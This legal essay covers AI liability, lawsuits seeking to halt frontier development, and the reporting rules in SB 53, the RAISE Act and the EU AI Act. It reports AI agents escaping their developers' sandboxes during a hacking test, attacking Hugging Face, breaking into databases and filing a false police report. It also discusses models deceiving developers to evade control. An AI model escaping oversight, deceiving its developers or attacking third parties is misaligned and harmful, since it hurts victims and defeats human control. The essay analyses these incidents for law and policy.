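The source of an AI disaster may also be hard to identify. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. After a worse incident, or with a less forthcoming developer, victims might never find out whose model caused the harm. The rule from the quail-hunting case would help them only if they could show that every developer they sued had been careless.

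### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports.

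Their legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
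- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

The suit seeks a halt and does not plead a failure to warn. A claim that the defendants stayed silent would have conflicted with the rest of the case, because the plaintiffs' best evidence of the danger is the defendants' own repeated statements about it. A ruling for either side would not settle whether a duty to warn exists.

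This statute avoids several problems that a negligence claim would face. The plaintiffs do not need to show that AI has injured someone, and they are not asking for damages, but they must have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that diverting resources can meet this requirement if the organization does it to protect an existing mission and not to prepare the lawsuit. This rule is more generous to plaintiffs than the federal rule in *Clapper* on the cost of precautions.

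The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a judge to prevent a disaster that may never happen. They say that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall protecting Georgia's vote-count data. These incidents help the plaintiffs as the smells and spills helped the village of Wilsonville, by showing that the activity is already interfering with other people. But the reports the plaintiffs cite attribute all four incidents to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so they need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

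The incidents also support a narrower order than the one the plaintiffs want. If agents escape because of faulty sandboxes and poor monitoring, a judge could order better sandboxes and monitoring. To justify stopping all new models, the plaintiffs have to rely on the larger catastrophe, and even Amodei's 25 percent falls well short of the "highly probable" harm that the Illinois court required. That figure might be more than enough under Justice Ryan's proposal to accept a lower probability for a graver harm. California judges have some room to reason this way when deciding on a temporary order, since they weigh the claimant's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

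An order that stopped five of the largest AI developers would also deprive the public of any benefits their new models could bring, including in medicine, and a judge may think only a legislature should make that choice. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about such cases two months before this one began. By November 13, according to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment.

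State governments have asked for somewhat less. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's request is easier to enforce, because a court can check whether an outside inspector has been appointed but would have great difficulty deciding whose values to use and whether a model is aligned with them.

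California's own suit seeks an order to remove the nuisance, repayment of money and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If 80 losses of control each counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state may count violations differently, but the order would probably matter more to a company of this size. The state comes closer than the nonprofits to alleging a failure to warn, because it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. But like the nonprofits, it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may not decide whether negligence law required a warning.

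### The trial over the OpenAI blockade

A San Francisco jury had already heard about the danger in a criminal case. In February 2025, members of the group Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that Wynd Kaufmyn, now 69, locked the doors. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She received a 14-day sentence, about half of which she had already served.

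*הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that the jury was not persuaded that fear of superhuman AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that the defendant argued necessity. In California, this defense requires an emergency that threatens significant harm, a reasonable belief that the act was necessary to prevent it, and no adequate legal alternative. A guilty verdict does not show which requirement a defendant failed to meet, or whether the jurors reached the question of imminent danger.

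The jurors could have accepted that the danger was real and still convicted the defendant, because locking one company's doors for a few hours was unlikely to prevent it and she was free to campaign in other ways. A developer should therefore not be able to cite the verdict as a finding that the risk is imaginary. The defendant also had to prove that there was an emergency, while someone suing over a failure to warn can succeed by showing that a careful company would have warned people long before there was one.

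## Statutes and damages rules that do not wait for harm

A legislature can specify what companies must disclose about a danger, and fine those that don't comply, before any accident happens. California did this for frontier AI in 2025, New York has followed, and the European Union has its own rules. Plaintiffs cannot recover damages for negligence at that stage because risk alone is not an injury.

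After a catastrophe, the company responsible may be bankrupt, or nobody may be left to sue it. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay for the risk of one earlier, when a smaller accident happens.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on frontier AI safety. It covers developers whose general-purpose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

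The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
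- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The California statute settles some points that negligence law leaves open. It counts intangible property, which the Third Restatement does not, so the theft of a database could qualify if the loss were large enough. The legislature's findings also name loss of control as a concern, which would make it harder for a developer to argue in a California court that the danger was pure speculation.

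But the definition specifies how large the harm must be, not how likely. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth and a 1 percent chance of killing 60 people both involve a large enough harm. A company could argue that only the second risk is "material", although the first has a far higher expected death toll. The statute also lets each company choose its own thresholds for when a model's abilities become dangerous. It therefore leaves open much of the question of how likely a harm must be, and the company is the first to answer it.

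New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### What the public learns and what officials learn

In California, large AI developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details. These requirements should raise less of a free-speech problem than the glyphosate warning did, because companies mostly disclose facts about their own work and do not have to call their models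 dangerous.

More urgent information goes only to officials. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

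These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the statute does not mention passing them to the people in danger. Starting in 2027, the office must write an annual report that combines the incidents and removes the names.

New York's version is similar but has a shorter deadline. Developers must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The reports are confidential there too, although the state can share them with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

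Both states require companies to report to the government, but neither requires them to warn the people a model endangers. The published summaries are the closest thing to a public warning, and they come out when a company releases a model rather than when something goes wrong.

### The attack that fell below the threshold

California officials concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A critical safety incident usually requires a death, a bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these.

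One exception requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test, but nobody had designed that test to make them attack Hugging Face. An official who thought the agents had deceived OpenAI could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion, that OpenAI had to report the incident.

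Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

They have a good case. Near misses are some of the best evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened, and SB 53 lets companies keep most of them to themselves. A lower threshold would produce many reports of harmless laboratory failures, but an office that has to prepare for disasters could surely read 80 of them. A lower threshold would not have been enough for Hugging Face, however. The attack lasted two and a half days, and even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the state and no duty to tell the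 victim.

### Europe's broader definition

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead of "catastrophic risk" and defines it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the European market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks.

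The company must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A single death can count as a serious incident, as can serious damage to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, including ten days for a death and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The attack on Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category much better than it fits California's definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

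The European public sees less of this information than the Commission does. Companies must publish a summary of their training data, and those that signed the code may also have to publish shortened safety documents. The Act, like the American laws, requires companies to report incidents to officials.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
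| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Duty to warn the people at risk | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

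The penalties differ greatly. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion. MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's legislature first approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to match California's more closely.

### Effects on an ordinary negligence claim

A company that obeys these American laws can still be negligent, because both states preserve duties under other law. For example, a developer that files its report on time may still owe a warning to a company its agents are about to attack. New York's law does not let private individuals sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can collect the penalty.

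A violation of SB 53 could still help an injured person's negligence claim. California courts can presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and to protect people like the claimant. A developer would reply that SB 53 exists to inform officials. The claimant's lawyer would quote the legislature's statement that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, although that statement creates no duty by itself.

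The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress could override these laws, though an executive order cannot repeal them. SB 53 provides that federal law prevails where the two conflict. New York is still preparing to enforce its Act, and its attorney general announced a special AI unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

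### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Disclosure laws penalize companies for staying silent about a danger but don't charge them for creating it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. A company that expects to pay only for accidents it can afford to compensate will therefore take too many risks.

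Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. One accepted reason for them is that many wrongs never lead to a successful lawsuit. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, multiplying each award by four makes it pay for all of them. Weil would extend this reasoning to a catastrophe after which nobody could collect. When an AI system causes a smaller, related accident, the company would pay both for the accident and for having risked the catastrophe.

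Suppose p is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and q is the probability of the smaller accident. In its simplest form, the punitive award is

D = (p × L) / q

The company pays D only if the smaller accident happens, so its expected payment is q × D, which equals p × L, the expected loss from the catastrophe.

Imagine that a company wants to release a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. There is also a 5 percent chance that the model will escape and do $50 million of damage before somebody stops it. The award for the smaller accident would be

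D = (0.0001 × $10 trillion) / 0.05 = $20 billion

If the company owed only compensation, it would expect to pay 5 percent of $50 million, or $2.5 million. Under Weil's rule, it would expect to pay about $1 billion more and would be willing to spend up to that much to make the catastrophe impossible.

The company might instead find a cheap way to prevent the small accident without doing much to prevent the large one. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, Weil accepts that this is a problem. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks rise and fall together.

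One way to do this is to multiply the award by the percentage reduction in the chance of the catastrophe divided by the percentage reduction in the chance of the small accident. If the most cost-effective precaution would cut the chance of the small accident by 50 percent but the chance of the catastrophe by only 10 percent, the ratio is 0.2 and the award falls from $20 billion to $4 billion. For a company that expects an award of that size, the precaution lowers the chance of paying by 2.5 percentage points, which saves $100 million in expected damages. This equals the expected catastrophic loss that the precaution prevents, so the incentive is right. With the full $20 billion award, the company would save $500 million, five times the expected catastrophic loss prevented.

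The injured person does not need $20 billion, and Weil suggests that part of the money could go into a fund for AI safety.

### Whether carelessness should matter

Weil would also make developers liable without proof of carelessness. Under negligence law, a claimant must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In his view, deciding not to build or release the system does not count as such a precaution.

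Ramakrishnan disagrees. A court can find it careless to release a model at all if the remaining danger is too great, just as the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended a model's dangerous behavior by calling it impossible to predict or prevent. A jury could easily conclude from such a defense that the company should never have released the model.

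He adds that strict liability can weaken incentives when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer choice gives it some chance of persuading a jury that it was careful and keeping its assets.

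That is a good reason to keep negligence for the catastrophe itself. It is a weaker objection to Weil's punitive damages, because he wants courts to award them after smaller accidents, while the company can still pay.

### Problems with the award

The formula depends on a probability that nobody can measure. In the example, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would make the award $200 million, and a one-in-100 chance would make it $2 trillion. Weil hopes that technical researchers can help courts apply the formula. They might narrow the range, but each side would still hire its own experts, as in the Roundup trials. If a court refuses to estimate the probability and awards nothing for the catastrophe, it is in effect treating the probability as zero. A legislature could avoid some of the argument by setting fixed awards for particular kinds of accident, which would be cruder but easier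 to predict.

Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, and Weil acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on risks that never materialized. He believes courts have the power to change both rules but thinks legislation is more likely.

Legislation would not remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will satisfy due process. The formula's $20 billion award is 400 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, a little over 2 percent of that amount.

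Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly everyone in a global catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. A penalty payable to the state might avoid the limit on the ratio of punitive to actual damages, though courts would then ask whether it was an excessive fine.

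The scheme also depends on a small accident happening first. When a reader raised this, Weil conceded that his framework "wouldn't work very well" if such accidents were rare, or if AI company leaders expected them to be. Under the formula, if the chance of the smaller accident were 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, the award would rise to $1 trillion, which a company worth $500 billion could not pay.

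This objection is less serious than when Weil wrote, because the incidents of 2026 show that AI agents do escape and cause limited damage before anything worse happens. But a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no earlier damage for a court to rule on.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance as a partial answer. A company could train or release an advanced model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the company could afford, so a second and probably more cautious party would share the decision. This could work even if the first accident were so severe that there could be no later ones. But insurers cannot cover losses larger than their own resources, and California does not allow insurance to pay punitive damages, so the legislature would have to change that rule as well.

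### Why a company might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan's broader worry applies to every kind of liability, including negligence. A company that tests its product for dangers creates documents that can later prove it knew about them. Those documents can also help a claimant prove causation and can justify punitive damages. A purely self-interested company may therefore decide not to run the test, or not to look closely at a bad result.

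Lawyers have seen this for decades with toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse for AI because developers have most of the expertise, so society depends on them to discover the dangers. He also shows how the law can reward the riskier choice. If a developer keeps a model on its own computers, its logs may show that a criminal used it for a cyberattack. If the developer publishes the weights, the victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used.

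Weil's proposal could make this problem much worse. Suppose the company in the example can run a test that might show the chance of catastrophe to be one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If a court learned of that result, the award would rise from $20 billion to $200 billion. With a 5 percent chance of the smaller accident, the bad result would add $9 billion to the company's expected liability, which would give its general counsel a strong reason to advise against the test.

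Liability also gives companies reasons to test. Careful testing is evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may punish a company that deliberately avoided finding out about a danger. Bad results can lead to repairs that reduce the chance of paying damages. Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure would discourage disclosure even without lawsuits, since customers do not like to hear that a product is dangerous. The incentive to stay ignorant is real, but nobody has shown how large it is for AI developers.

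### Whether a duty to disclose solves this

A law that requires disclosure but not investigation can discourage companies from looking for risks, because a company that finds nothing has nothing to report. SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and allowing fines if they don't follow their published approach. But developers write the approach themselves, so they can promise easy tests. The 15-day period for reporting an incident also starts only when the developer discovers it. The European Union does better because it requires companies to test their models whether or not they have promised to.

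The American penalties are also too small to prevent concealment on their own. A $1 million fine would not deter a company that could avoid $9 billion of expected liability by hiding a test result, even if the state were certain to catch it. The state might not catch it, however. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

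The whistleblower rules may do more than the fines to keep companies from hiding test results. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. A manager who wants to hide a result therefore has to trust everyone who has seen it not to report it. However, employees have much less to report if the company never ran the test.

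Confidentiality could also make companies more willing to report, because claimants cannot get the reports through a public records request. But neither state protects the same information from a claimant who asks for it during a lawsuit. Full protection would encourage more candor with officials, though it would also hide evidence from the people the danger injured.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead impose extra damages on a developer that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the developer's directors could be personally liable for failing to hire those evaluators. These rules would reward investigation more directly than SB 53 does, but they too would apply only after somebody had been hurt and had won a lawsuit.

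He doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. Two years later, with dangerous capabilities emerging, he concluded that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent people the power to check the work before anyone is harmed.

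Without another statute, New York could require developers to publish information about near misses, because the office that runs the RAISE Act can consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it happens. But a rule requiring developers to contact the people in danger directly would probably need new legislation.
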